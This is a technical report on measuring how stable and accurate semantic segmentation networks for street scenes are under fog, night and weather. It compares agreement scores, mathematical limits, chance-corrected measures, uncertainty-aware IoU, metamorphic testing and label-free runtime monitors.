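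| Errors on the modified image | $r$ | $l$ | $g$ | $w$ | $v$ | $a$ | $b$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly as before | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Same pixels, other wrong labels | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Moved to other pixels | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| As before, plus new ones | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
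| Moved, plus new ones | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Agreement is 0.8 when the errors move and also when new errors join the old ones, although only the new errors reduce accuracy.

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves the limit based on the sum of the error rates for a related problem, in which two trained models classify the same unmodified images. It calls their disagreement "churn" and points out that two inaccurate models can have none, for example if a fully deterministic training procedure is run twice and produces identical models. The paper concludes that churn can't be inferred from accuracy and has to be measured separately. The same applies to disagreement between one network's predictions on two versions of an image.

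### The limits also hold for IoU

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) derives the sum-of-errors limit differently, for two-class classifiers. It treats the two sets of predictions and the true labels as three points, and defines the distance between any two points as the share of answers that differ. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two sets of predictions is at most the sum of their distances from the true labels, which are their error rates.

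If we go from the original prediction to the modified one via the true labels, the inequality is $1 - S \le (1-a) + (1-b)$, which gives the lower limit on $S$. If we go from the original prediction to the true labels via the modified prediction, it is $1 - a \le (1-S) + (1-b)$, or $S \le 1 + a - b$. Swapping the two predictions gives $S \le 1 - a + b$, and the smaller of these two bounds is the upper limit.

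The argument requires only that the scores come from a distance, so it also works for IoU, because $1 - \text{IoU}$ is a distance, called the Jaccard distance. *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (2016) gives two short proofs of this and lists several older ones, and *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices* (2026) credits the result to a 1971 publication.

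One known proof that $1 - \text{IoU}$ satisfies the triangle inequality puts all the pixels of an image in a random order. Each car mask then has a first pixel in that order. Two masks have the same first pixel exactly when the first pixel of their union belongs to both of them. The probability of this is the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union, which is the IoU, so $1 - \text{IoU}$ is the probability that their first pixels differ. For any three masks A, B and C, if the first pixels of A and C differ, then the first pixel of B must differ from at least one of them. The probability that the first pixels differ for A and C therefore can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for A and B and for B and C.

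For mIoU, we average these distances over classes, and the average still obeys the triangle inequality. *Pointwise Metrics for Clustering Evaluation* (2024) proves a similar result for weighted averages of metrics that compare clusterings. The limits apply to mIoU if all three scores average over the same classes and images, with the same weights. Using a fixed list of classes and assigning an IoU of 1 to any class that neither map contains meets this condition.

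The limits that accuracy places on agreement can fail if the two are measured with different metrics. Suppose an image has 99 road pixels and one pedestrian pixel, and the network labels everything correctly until fog makes it label the pedestrian as road. Its mIoU accuracy over the two classes falls from 1 to 0.495, so mIoU agreement can be at most 0.495, which is its actual value. Pixel agreement is 0.99, which would look impossible next to the two mIoU accuracies.

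### The fog results within their limits

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues' fog experiment has all three scores for both networks, so we can see how much room the accuracies left for agreement to vary. For accuracies $a$ and $b$, the distance between the limits is $2(1 - \max(a,b))$, and the position of $S$ between them is

$$\text{position} = \frac{S - (a + b - 1)}{2\,(1 - \max(a,b))}$$

The position is 0 at the lower limit and 1 at the upper limit. This index is improvised, but it shows how the networks compare after allowing for their different accuracies.

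| Fog | Network | Limits on agreement | Agreement | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Plain | 0.40–0.90 | 0.766 | 0.73 |
| Low | Normalized | 0.47–0.93 | 0.826 | 0.77 |
| Middle | Plain | 0.29–0.79 | 0.621 | 0.66 |
| Middle | Normalized | 0.39–0.85 | 0.714 | 0.70 |
| High | Plain | 0.15–0.65 | 0.478 | 0.66 |
| High | Normalized | 0.25–0.71 | 0.609 | 0.78 |

The normalized network is still ahead at every fog density, but its lead is small in low and middle fog. To express the lead in units of agreement, we can place the plain network at the same relative position within its limits as the normalized network has within its own. In low fog, this would raise the plain network's agreement from 0.766 to 0.787, so about 0.02 of the original difference of 0.06 remains. In middle fog, about 0.02 of 0.09 remains, and in high fog, about 0.06 of 0.13.

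This adjustment is probably too strict. It subtracts the effect of higher accuracy in fog, but the normalized network may be more accurate in fog partly because its labels change less. The adjusted difference therefore leaves out correct labels that the layers keep unchanged in fog, whereas the raw difference counts everything as the layers' effect. A fair estimate of the difference in invariance probably lies between the two.

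The small leads of 0.04 in low and middle fog are also uncertain. Rounding the accuracies to two decimals could shift the gap between the networks' positions by about 0.03. The agreement scores may come from a single training run. If that run of the plain network were 0.02 more accurate in low fog than the ten-run average, its position would be 0.04 lower than in the table. Only the lead in high fog is large enough that errors of this size would not erase it.

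The calculation also assumes that all three scores combine classes and images in the same way. If they pool the pixels of all classes, as seems likely, each IoU corresponds to a share of matching pixels equal to $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. Repeating the calculation with these shares gives positions of 0.78, 0.73 and 0.76 for the plain network and 0.81, 0.76 and 0.92 for the normalized one. The order doesn't change, and the gap in high fog widens.

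### Counting only pixels that were right at first

A more common approach is to ignore the pixels that the network got wrong in the original image. Conditional stability is the share of initially correct pixels that stay correct:

$$\frac{r}{r + l} = \frac{r}{a}$$

Cheng and colleagues' worst-case measure has the same denominator but counts the pixels that become wrong. When the fog is fixed, there is no worst case to search for, so conditional stability is 1 minus that measure. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) similarly restricts its study of small image classifiers under adversarial attack to 3,000 initially correct images per model. The stated reason is that images the model already gets wrong can look stable for trivial reasons.

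Since $b = r + g$, conditional stability equals $b/a - g/a$, which is the retention ratio of pixel accuracy minus the contribution of the pixels that the network got right only after the change. Corrected errors therefore can't offset new ones, as they can in the retention ratio.

It is also possible to estimate conditional stability from published scores. The values of $a$, $b$ and $S$ determine all five shares except for one unknown. Writing $v$ in terms of the others gives $v = 1 - a - b - S + 2r$, and since no share can be negative,

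$$\frac{a + b + S - 1}{2} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \min(a, b, S)$$

If the fog scores pool the pixels of all classes, conditional stability must lie in these ranges:

| Fog | Plain | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 88–92% | 92–95% |
| Middle | 77–82% | 84–88% |
| High | 63–67% | 73–75% |

In middle and high fog, the ranges don't overlap. On this reading of the scores, the normalized network kept a larger share of its correct labels, regardless of how its errors changed. This is a stronger result than the published agreement scores alone provide, but it has the same uncertainty about training runs.

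Conditional stability has two weaknesses. First, the network that labels everything "road" scores 100%, because it is right on every road pixel and stays right when conditions change. Second, each network is tested on a different set of pixels. Suppose an image has 900 easy pixels and 100 hard ones. A weak network gets only the easy pixels right and keeps all of them in fog, so it scores 100%. A better network gets all 1,000 right in clear air and loses 50 of the hard ones in fog, so it scores 95%, even though it is right on 950 pixels in fog and the weak network is right on 900.

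An evaluator can avoid this by testing both networks only on the pixels that both labeled correctly in the original image. In the example, both would then score 100%. But these pixels are mostly easy ones, so the comparison leaves out the distant pedestrians and thin poles that only the better network labeled correctly at first and could get wrong when the environment changes.

### Comparing networks with the same original accuracy

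Laugros and colleagues compare retention ratios only between networks of similar original accuracy. Doing the same for agreement solves only part of the problem. If two networks have the same original accuracy $a$ and both lose accuracy after the change, their upper and lower limits on agreement are the same distance apart, $2(1-a)$, but both limits are higher for the network with the higher accuracy after the change, $b$. If $b$ is also the same, the two networks have the same limits, and any difference in agreement must come from where the errors fall and which wrong labels the networks predict.

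Such pairs are rare among published networks, but an experimenter can create them. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues trained each U-Net ten times, with average accuracies in clear weather of 0.75 and 0.77. Some runs of the plain network may well be as accurate as some runs of the normalized one. Comparing the agreement of these equally accurate runs in fog would remove much of the doubt about the small leads above.

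The choice of pairs can introduce bias. A plain run that scores 0.77 may owe part of its score to luck with the test images, in which case it would score lower on other images. It is safer to match the runs on the 300 validation images and measure agreement on the 500 test images. Networks matched on overall accuracy may also differ in accuracy on individual classes. One may be better at roads and the other at people, and fog affects the two classes differently.

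### Correcting for chance

Two accurate predictions agree on many pixels even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, subtracts this expected agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses it to compare the errors of humans and image classifiers. In the paper's introductory example, people and networks classify the same 160 line drawings, and kappa depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, regardless of which class was chosen.

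To use it here, treat the predictions on the original and modified images as the two raters. The observed overlap is the share of pixels that are right both times or wrong both times, $r + w + v$. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{(r + w + v) - \big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big]}{1 - \big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big]}$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means that the errors overlap as much as chance would predict, a positive value means more overlap, and a negative value means less. In the line-drawing example, networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were not more consistent with people.

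Kappa doesn't remove the effect of accuracy, however. Suppose accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and the errors are fully nested, so that every pixel that was wrong before is still wrong. No greater overlap is possible with these accuracies. The observed overlap is 0.8 and the expected overlap is $0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.66}{1 - 0.66} = 0.41$$

A network whose accuracy stays at 0.9 can reach a $\kappa$ of 1. Comparing the two values would therefore mostly reflect the loss of accuracy again. Dividing $\kappa$ by the highest value that the accuracies allow would correct for this, much as the position index does.

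Kappa on correctness also ignores changes from one wrong label to another. Here are the scores for the five invented cases:

| Errors on the modified image | Conditional stability | $\kappa$ | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly as before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same pixels, other wrong labels | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Moved to other pixels | 0.89 | −0.11 | 0 |
| As before, plus new ones | 0.78 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Moved, plus new ones | 0.67 | −0.18 | 0 |

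When every error gets a different wrong label, 10% of the labels change, but conditional stability and $\kappa$ are still perfect. The position index detects this change, but it is also perfect for a network that has lost 20 points of accuracy, provided that the old errors stay the same. The network that labels everything "road" scores 1 on all three measures.

One can also compute kappa from the predicted labels alone. In the earlier example of 100 pixels, 92% of the labels matched and chance alone would give 44%, so $\kappa$ is $(0.92 - 0.44)/(1 - 0.44)$, or 0.86. This corrects for the chance agreement that large classes such as road produce, but not for accuracy. It does identify the "road" network, because chance agreement there is 100% and $\kappa$ is 0/0, which is undefined.

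### Comparing a network with the general trend

More accurate networks usually do better on modified images too, so one can ask whether a network does better than its original accuracy would predict. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) calls this effective robustness. From a collection of 204 image classifiers, the study takes the ones without any special training for robustness and fits a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy under a change of conditions from ordinary accuracy. A network's effective robustness is then

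$$\rho = b - \beta(a)$$

We can apply this to the segmentation networks in Kamann and Rother's benchmark, using average mIoU under the five changes of light and weather. A straight line fitted to the six DeepLabv3+ networks predicts 26.3 for FCN8s, which scores 32.2, and 48.6 for GSCNN, which scores 50.1. FCN8s therefore has an effective robustness of 5.9 points and GSCNN only 1.5, although GSCNN is far more accurate in bad conditions. The 5.9 is a rough figure because FCN8s is much less accurate than the networks used to fit the line. PSPNet falls about 11 points below the line, which confirms that it copes unusually badly for a network of its accuracy.

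The 2020 study warns that effective robustness alone doesn't make a training method useful. It also defines relative robustness, which is how much a method raises $b$ compared with the same network without it, and requires both values to be positive. A method that greatly lowers $a$ and slightly lowers $b$ can have positive effective robustness, but its relative robustness is negative. Few of the classifiers in the study met both requirements, and none had large values of both.

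Effective robustness corrects for original accuracy better than the retention ratio, because it compares a network with other real networks instead of assuming that losses are proportional. But it still depends only on the two accuracies, $a$ and $b$. Two networks whose accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7 have the same effective robustness, even if their agreements are 0.6 and 0.8.

The idea could also work for agreement. With $a$, $b$ and $S$ for a few dozen networks, one could fit the typical agreement for each pair of accuracies and call a network unusually invariant if its agreement is higher. This would be better than the position index because it would use the agreement that real networks achieve instead of the extremes that are mathematically possible. However, published agreement scores cover too few networks to do this.

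### Reporting the scores separately

Each of these remedies combines at least two properties into one number, and each can give a high score to a poor network. Reporting the properties separately is simpler. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) does this for 186 image classifiers trained to withstand adversarial attacks. It lists each model's accuracy under attack next to its loss of ordinary accuracy, and doesn't combine the two because the trade-off is "inherently two-dimensional".

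Bunzel's results also show that the size of such a loss of accuracy depends on the model used for comparison. In the largest group of models, which classify the small CIFAR-10 images, ordinary accuracy is on average 12.0 points below the best ordinary model's, but only 7.6 points below that of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. The second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method, although about half of the matches across the benchmark have similar rather than identical architectures.

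A reader can learn a lot about a segmentation network from its accuracy on the modified images and the agreement between its two predictions. The "road" network has an agreement of 1 but a pixel accuracy of 0.4, so it is invariant but inaccurate. If the accuracy on the original images is also reported, the reader can calculate the limits on agreement and narrow the possible range of conditional stability. It is better still to publish all five shares, for the whole image and for each class, which anyone with the true labels and both predictions can do. A reader can calculate any of the pixel scores above from these shares. The shares for each class would also show whether pedestrians that disappear in fog are offset by better labels for the sky.

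### When an unchanged label is a guess

Counting an unchanged correct label as a success, as this report has done so far, is questionable where fog or darkness has removed the evidence for that label. An unchanged prediction there is over-invariance, and it can be a guess that happens to match the correct label.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes the wider problem in image classifiers, which can be too insensitive to changes that matter for their task as well as too sensitive to changes that don't. The paper constructs images whose content has changed while the network's response stays the same. Dense fog is a less obvious case because the true label doesn't change. The car is still there, but the image may no longer contain any sign of it.

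The fog equation shows when this happens. In fog with a visibility of about 50 metres, three times as dense as the high fog in Hernández-Cámara and colleagues' experiment, the transmission at 150 metres is $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001. If the airlight is 200, a dark car with a pixel value of 40 in clear air has a value of 199.98 at that distance, which an ordinary image file stores as 200. The car is indistinguishable from the airlight beyond about 96 metres.

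Suppose two streets are identical except that one has a car 150 metres away and the other has empty road there. In fog dense enough to hide the car, the two images are the same, so the network must give that patch the same label in both. In clear air, an accurate network labels the patch "car" in one street and "road" in the other. Its prediction must therefore change between clear air and fog in at least one of the streets, so it cannot be invariant to this fog in general.

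Perfect agreement between predictions in clear weather and in fog is the wrong target when the fog completely hides part of the street. Suppose that 10% of streets have a car in the hidden spot and the rest have only road. The highest possible agreement for those pixels is 0.9, which the network gets by always predicting "road" in the fog. If such pixels make up 20% of the image and the rest remain readable, the highest possible agreement for the image is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$. Higher agreement over many images would suggest that information is leaking into the test, for example through simulated fog that follows the outlines of labelled objects.

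Context can raise the ceiling. The top of a street image is usually sky, and a road that is visible for 50 metres probably continues. A network that fills in such regions correctly has learned something useful about streets. But context is a much better guide to sky and road than to whether a pedestrian is present, so the ceiling is probably lowest for the classes that matter most for safety.

### How ACDC marks and scores unreadable regions

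Sakaridis and colleagues built a record of unreadable regions into ACDC. Their annotators first labelled each image taken in bad conditions on its own, leaving out every pixel that they could not assign to a single class with certainty. They then looked at a clear-weather photograph of the same place and the image's source video, so they could fill in missing labels and correct mistakes. Pixels that were still unclear stayed unlabelled and don't count in the evaluation.

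Comparing the labels from the two stages produces a mask that marks each pixel "invalid" if its label changed and "valid" if it stayed the same. In one snowy image, for instance, the annotators couldn't tell what was in the lower right corner until the clear photograph showed that it was road. The corner therefore has the true label "road" and is marked invalid, because the snowy image alone wasn't enough to identify it.

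This makes it possible to reward a network for reporting low confidence on invalid pixels. In the task that Sakaridis and colleagues call uncertainty-aware segmentation, the network outputs a label and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The evaluator picks a threshold and treats every pixel with a lower confidence as predicted invalid. This counts in the network's favour if the pixel is invalid and against it if the pixel is valid. The evaluator repeats the calculation for thresholds across the range and averages the results to get the average uncertainty-aware IoU (AUIoU).

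Suppose fog has made 20 of a car's 100 pixels unreadable. The network labels the 80 readable pixels correctly with a confidence of 1 and labels the other 20 as road. Its ordinary IoU for "car" is 0.8. If its confidence on the 20 pixels is 0, AUIoU is 1 (ignoring the threshold of exactly 0). If its confidence there is 0.5, the pixels count as successes at half of the thresholds, and AUIoU is 0.9. If its confidence there is also 1, AUIoU equals ordinary IoU.

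Sakaridis and colleagues tested three ways of setting the confidence, without changing the predicted labels. These are the results for DeepLabv3+ networks trained separately on each condition:

| Condition | Full confidence everywhere | Highest softmax probability | The true mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 68.7 | 66.4 | 73.1 |
| Night | 59.2 | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Rain | 73.5 | 70.6 | 75.0 |
| Snow | 70.5 | 67.9 | 72.0 |

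Knowing exactly which pixels are unreadable would add 7.9 points at night but only 1.5 in rain or snow. Much more of the network's error at night therefore comes from regions that people can't read either. Using the network's softmax probabilities as confidence gives lower scores than full confidence in all four conditions, presumably because they are low on many readable pixels and high on some unreadable ones. Sakaridis and colleagues also trained a different network on the masks, and its learned confidence scored 52.0%, slightly below the 53.0% for full confidence. These results date from 2021, and newer methods may do better.

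AUIoU doesn't penalise over-invariance directly. If a network labels a pixel "car" with full confidence when the car there can't be seen, the pixel still counts as correct, as it does in ordinary IoU. But such guesses are sometimes wrong, while low confidence on an unreadable pixel counts as a success at every threshold above that confidence. Over many images, a network therefore scores better by assigning these pixels low confidence than by guessing confidently.

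### What agreement should be expected

The ACDC masks suggest measuring agreement separately for readable and unreadable pixels. Agreement should be 1 where the modified image still shows what is there and the scene hasn't changed. Where the image no longer shows what is there, the label need not stay the same, and checking whether the network's confidence has dropped is more informative. Effective invariance, Deng and colleagues' combination of agreement and confidence, is a particularly poor measure for these pixels because it rises with confidence when the label stays the same, and so gives its highest score to a confident guess.

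ACDC is awkward for this purpose because its paired photographs don't line up exactly. Simulated fog is easier to work with. In Foggy Cityscapes, one can group pixels by transmission and report agreement for each band, such as above 0.5, from 0.05 to 0.5, and below 0.05. The last band contains everything beyond the visibility distance. Lower agreement there is reasonable if agreement in the first band stays high, but a loss of agreement in the first band indicates a problem with light fog.

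These bands would also help interpret the normalized U-Net's lead in high fog, the only lead that is fairly secure. If the lead comes from pixels with high transmission, the added layers help the network use evidence that is still in the image. If it comes mainly from pixels where almost nothing is visible, the network may just be more likely to predict the usual layout of a street. The published averages don't show which explanation is right.

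Any boundary between readable and unreadable pixels is partly arbitrary. ACDC's masks reflect what people could identify, and Sakaridis and colleagues told the annotators to be cautious, so some invalid pixels probably still contain usable evidence. For example, a difference of three or four brightness levels is hard for a person to see on a screen, but a network could learn to use it. The invalid pixels also include some that annotators first labelled wrongly and then corrected, where the image was misleading rather than blank. An unchanged label on an invalid pixel is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the network was guessing.

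## Does stability measured without labels predict accuracy?

ACDC's annotators needed 3.3 hours per image, so labelling 100 new night scenes at that rate would take 330 hours. Measuring how well a network's predictions agree on two versions of those scenes requires no annotators. If agreement rose and fell with accuracy, an engineer could use it to choose a network for a new city, or to notice that a network had started to fail after dark. There is strong evidence of this link for image classifiers, but little for segmentation networks.

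### The correlation in image classifiers

Deng and colleagues ran the largest test in the 2022 study that introduced effective invariance (EI), the score that combines agreement with confidence. They evaluated 150 ImageNet classifiers on eight test sets, which included ordinary photographs, sketches, artworks and blurred images. They rotated each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or removed its colour, and averaged each classifier's EI over the images. They compared these averages with the classifiers' accuracy on the unaltered images.

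In the main results for rotation, the correlation between EI and accuracy was above 0.915. For colour removal, it was 0.940 on artworks and similar pictures, 0.900 on ordinary validation images and 0.868 on a newly collected version of them. On two test sets where 83 of the classifiers got less than 20% of the images right, the correlation was still around 0.88 or higher.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence did much worse. Low divergence means high agreement, so divergence should have a strong negative correlation with accuracy. The correlation was −0.861 on the ordinary validation images, but −0.173, 0.131 and −0.297 on three harder sets, where EI still reached 0.910 to 0.928. On hard images, a classifier with low confidence often spreads its probability over many classes both before and after the change. The two distributions are then similar, so the divergence is low even though the classifier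 is mostly wrong.

All of these networks are classifiers, and neither rotating an image nor removing its colour simulates weather. Street scenes don't normally rotate, and if an image were rotated, a segmentation network's labels should rotate with it. Removing colour is a little closer to dusk but leaves the brightness unchanged. Deng and colleagues note that networks trained on pixel-level labels may show a different correlation. There still seems to be no test of EI on segmentation networks.

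Their most relevant result compares each classifier's EI with its accuracy across the sets of corrupted images in ImageNet-C, which includes fog, snow and brightness changes. The correlation was above 0.93 for three classifiers and above 0.90 for another three. They measured EI by rotating images that were already corrupted, so this use of EI doesn't need a clear version of the scene.

EI may not identify the better of two good classifiers, even if it correlates highly with accuracy across 150 of them. A correlation of 0.93 over a wide range of accuracies would drop to about 0.45 among networks whose accuracies are a fifth as spread out, if the scatter stayed the same. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) reports this kind of problem for text models, using predicted errors instead of agreement. Its best predictors reached average correlations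 above 0.62 where accuracies varied widely, but rankings were less reliable on a dataset where accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.015.

### How much of the correlation is built in?

Accuracy on original and rotated images sets a lower limit on how often a network's predictions for the two agree. Agreement can therefore correlate strongly with accuracy even when networks have no stability beyond what their accuracy produces. For example, four imaginary classifiers might have accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on the original images and be 80% as accurate on rotated ones. If their errors on the two sets are independent and never repeat the same wrong answer, their agreements are 0.29, 0.39, 0.51 and 0.65, and the correlation with accuracy is 0.998.

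The correlation is therefore poor evidence that invariance causes accuracy, but it could still be useful for prediction. The five shares of pixels from the previous section show when that works. Accuracy on the modified image is $b = r + g$ and agreement is $S = r + w$, so

$$b = S + g - w$$

Agreement overestimates accuracy in fog when the errors that stay the same ($w$) outnumber the ones that fog corrects ($g$). It can still rank networks correctly if $w - g$ is about the same for all of them, but this isn't guaranteed, and checking it requires labels.

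Confidence is the other component of EI. Deng and colleagues tested whether average confidence alone would predict accuracy as well as EI does. It correlated clearly with accuracy on the ordinary validation images but not strongly on the harder sets, so confidence can't explain the whole result. They describe EI's correlation on the harder sets as only "relatively stronger" than that of label agreement alone.

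The València fog scores allow a very small test on segmentation. Across two networks at three fog densities, which give six pairs of scores, the correlation between agreement and accuracy is 0.99. But agreement is 0.08 to 0.13 higher than accuracy in fog in all six pairs, so it needs calibrating before it can be used to estimate accuracy.

The calibration doesn't transfer perfectly, even between two such similar networks. In high fog, the normalized network's agreement is 0.609. Based on the plain network's scores, that should correspond to an accuracy of about 0.53, but the normalized network's accuracy is 0.48. The added layers raised agreement more than accuracy, so judging them by agreement would overestimate how much they improved accuracy.

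Stability may predict accuracy less well in networks trained directly for it. In Deng and colleagues' study, 14 versions of ResNet-50 trained with heavy augmentation departed from the general trend on one of the hard test sets, although three versions trained on more data followed it. Many segmentation methods now penalise inconsistent predictions during training, which makes agreement a doubtful guide to the accuracy of the resulting networks. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* maximises consistency only selectively, to learn which pixels are uncertain. Testing the result still required more than 700 new labelled images.

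### Confident, stable and always "road"

The network that labels everything "road" can get a perfect EI score, because it never changes its answer and can be fully confident. A label-free measure of dispersity, which is how widely the predictions spread over the classes, does catch it. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) measure dispersity as well as confidence because a classifier can be confident while predicting only a few of its classes. They compared 12 label-free scores for classifiers, not including EI. Scores that combine confidence and dispersity generally did best, and the nuclear norm was the most reliable.

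The score is calculated from a table of class probabilities, with a row for each of $n$ images and a column for each of $k$ classes. It is the sum of the table's singular values, divided by $\sqrt{\min(n,k)\cdot n}$. With two images and two classes, a classifier that confidently predicts a different class for each image scores 1. One that confidently predicts "road" for both scores 0.71, and one that gives the two classes equal probability for both images scores 0.5.

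This score suits street scenes poorly because their classes are so uneven. If each pixel is a row and there are 19 possible classes, a perfect and fully confident labelling of the earlier example, with 60 road pixels, 20 car pixels and 20 vegetation pixels, scores only 0.38. Deng and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that such scores may work poorly when classes are severely imbalanced. A simpler check for a road camera is to compare the predicted share of each class with its usual share, which would show if the network had stopped finding pedestrians.

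### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers use agreement as a test in metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. This helps with the many programs where nobody can say what the right output is for a given input. In the example from *MarMot* (2023), a tester slightly brightens an image, and the classifier's output should remain almost unchanged. If it changes much, the tester has found a fault without knowing what the image shows.

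Early work applied this to steering. *DeepTest* (2017) assumes that a car's steering angle shouldn't change much when the light or weather does. *DeepRoad* (2018) uses image generators to change the weather and counts the images on which the angle changes by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. *TigAug* (2025) requires a traffic light detector to give consistent results when software adds weather or camera effects. One of the relations in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) changes the weather to snow while keeping the lane's direction the same.

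The tolerance largely determines how many faults such a test finds. *DeepTest* notes that a strict relation raises many false alarms, while a loose one misses real faults. For a segmentation network, the tolerance could be a minimum agreement for each image. In the earlier example of five invented images, the plain network fails on four if the minimum is 0.8 and on two if it is 0.6. *DeepTest* bases its tolerance on the network's errors on the original images, which it measures against manual labels, so its test still needs some labels.

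*Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh, 2025) applies the method to a segmentation network, DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone, on Cityscapes. Their tool, SegRMT, blanks out regions, lines or colour channels and adds several kinds of noise. A genetic algorithm starts with 50 combinations of these changes, then keeps, mixes and alters the most damaging ones for up to 100 generations. The resulting images reduced the network's mIoU from 79.4% to 6.4%. Three standard adversarial attacks, which calculate harmful noise from the network's gradients, reduced it to between 8.5% and 21.7%.

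These results provide little evidence about weather, which Mzoughi and colleagues leave to future work. Their quality filter would even reject many images altered by weather. It requires a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of at least 20 decibels, which limits the typical change in a pixel value to about 25 levels out of 255. The earlier grey image has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. Dimming it to 60% of its brightness gives a PSNR of only 15.7 decibels, so the filter would reject an image darkened by ordinary dusk as too corrupted.

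Mzoughi and colleagues score the network's prediction on the modified image against the true labels rather than its prediction on the original image, so SegRMT also isn't metamorphic testing in the strict sense. Using the original prediction instead would remove the need for labels, and the genetic algorithm could then search for the combination of fog and dimming that changes the predicted class of the most pixels.

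Metamorphic testing misses errors that stay the same when the environment changes. If the network labels a parked lorry "building" in both sunshine and fog, the metamorphic relation holds and the test passes. *MarMot* states more generally that satisfying a metamorphic relation doesn't guarantee correct behaviour.

We can estimate the size of this blind spot in the València fog experiment. If the scores pool the pixels of all classes, the three published scores for each network limit the share of wrong pixels in the foggy image whose label was the same in clear air. A metamorphic test would miss all of these errors:

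| Fog | Plain U-Net | Normalized U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 38–52% | 46–60% |
| Middle | 22–35% | 29–42% |
| High | 18–25% | 31–34% |

The test misses roughly half of the errors in light fog, where most errors were already present in clear air. In high fog, it misses a larger share of the normalized network's errors than of the plain network's, so the number of faults found exaggerates the normalized network's advantage, although that network does make fewer errors overall.

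### Comparing neighbouring video frames

A car on the road has only one version of each scene, so Varghese, Bayzidi and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Temporal Consistency Metric for Video Segmentation in Highly-Automated Driving*, monitor a network by comparing its predictions on consecutive video frames. The car and everything around it may move between frames, so they first estimate each pixel's motion (its optical flow). They then shift the previous prediction accordingly and compute the mIoU between it and the current prediction.

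Varghese and colleagues tested five networks that are now several years old. Within a video, consistency and accuracy were positively correlated, at 0.72 to 0.97 on CamVid, which has true labels, and 0.54 to 0.95 on three Cityscapes videos. The Cityscapes videos have no labels, so the study used the output of HRNetv2, the strongest of the five networks, in place of labels. As a result, any error that a tested network shared with HRNetv2 counted as correct.

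Consistency was much less useful for comparing the accuracy of different networks. On the first Cityscapes video, ICNet and DeepLabv3+ were both 72.7% consistent, but their mIoU against HRNetv2's labels was 52.6% and 64.5% respectively. On CamVid, DeepLabv3+ was the third most consistent of the five networks and the least accurate. A drop in consistency may therefore be a useful warning about a network already installed in a car, but consistency is a poor basis for choosing between networks.

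The motion estimate adds its own errors. Zhang, Borse and colleagues note in *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation* that optical flow finds no match for a surface that was hidden in the other frame, and that a wrong match can make correct labels look inconsistent. They instead match each pixel to the one in the other frame with the most similar features, as computed by a separate network. On a driving video, the best match belonged to the same class 94.4% of the time. They then repeat the search among only the pixels with the same predicted label and measure how much worse the best match becomes. The all-"road" network passes this test too, because the restriction excludes no pixels.

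Gradual darkening is the hardest case for any comparison of neighbouring frames. If dusk takes half an hour and the camera records 15 frames per second, the change is spread over 27,000 frames. Even if 40% of the labels change permanently in that time, an average of only 0.0015% change per frame, which is too few to notice. The monitor would react only if the network's labels began to flicker as its confidence fell. Comparing the evening's predictions with stored daytime predictions for the same street would show the accumulated change, but it would have all the alignment problems of re-photographed scenes.

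### Predicting mIoU from a second task

Another kind of monitor gives the network a second task that the car can check without labels. *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (Klingner, Bär and colleagues) adds a branch that uses the camera image to estimate the distance at each pixel. A lidar measures the true distances, and a fitted curve converts the share of good distance estimates into a predicted mIoU.

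On 150 test images from KITTI, a German driving dataset, the predicted mIoU was off by 5.33 points on average. Judging from the published correlation of 0.84, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about half that of always guessing the average mIoU. Averaging over 11 frames cut the mean error to 3.02 points, with an estimated delay of 50 seconds. Klingner and colleagues consider this delay acceptable for slow changes such as nightfall, although they drew the 11 frames at random from the test images instead of from a video. Sharing more layers between the two tasks reduced the single-image error to 4.07 points, but it also lowered the segmentation mIoU from 39.4% to 33.9%, a large loss in exchange for a better estimate of accuracy.

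This monitor judges each frame separately, so it can detect slow darkening that a comparison of neighbouring frames would miss. Lidar also works in the dark. The monitor's weakness is the fitted curve, which Klingner and colleagues calibrated on noise and adversarial attacks. The two tasks' scores were not closely related on unaltered images, so the prediction relies on both getting worse together. If darkness hides the difference between road and pavement but the network still correctly predicts flat ground, the distance estimates will stay accurate and the predicted mIoU will be too high.

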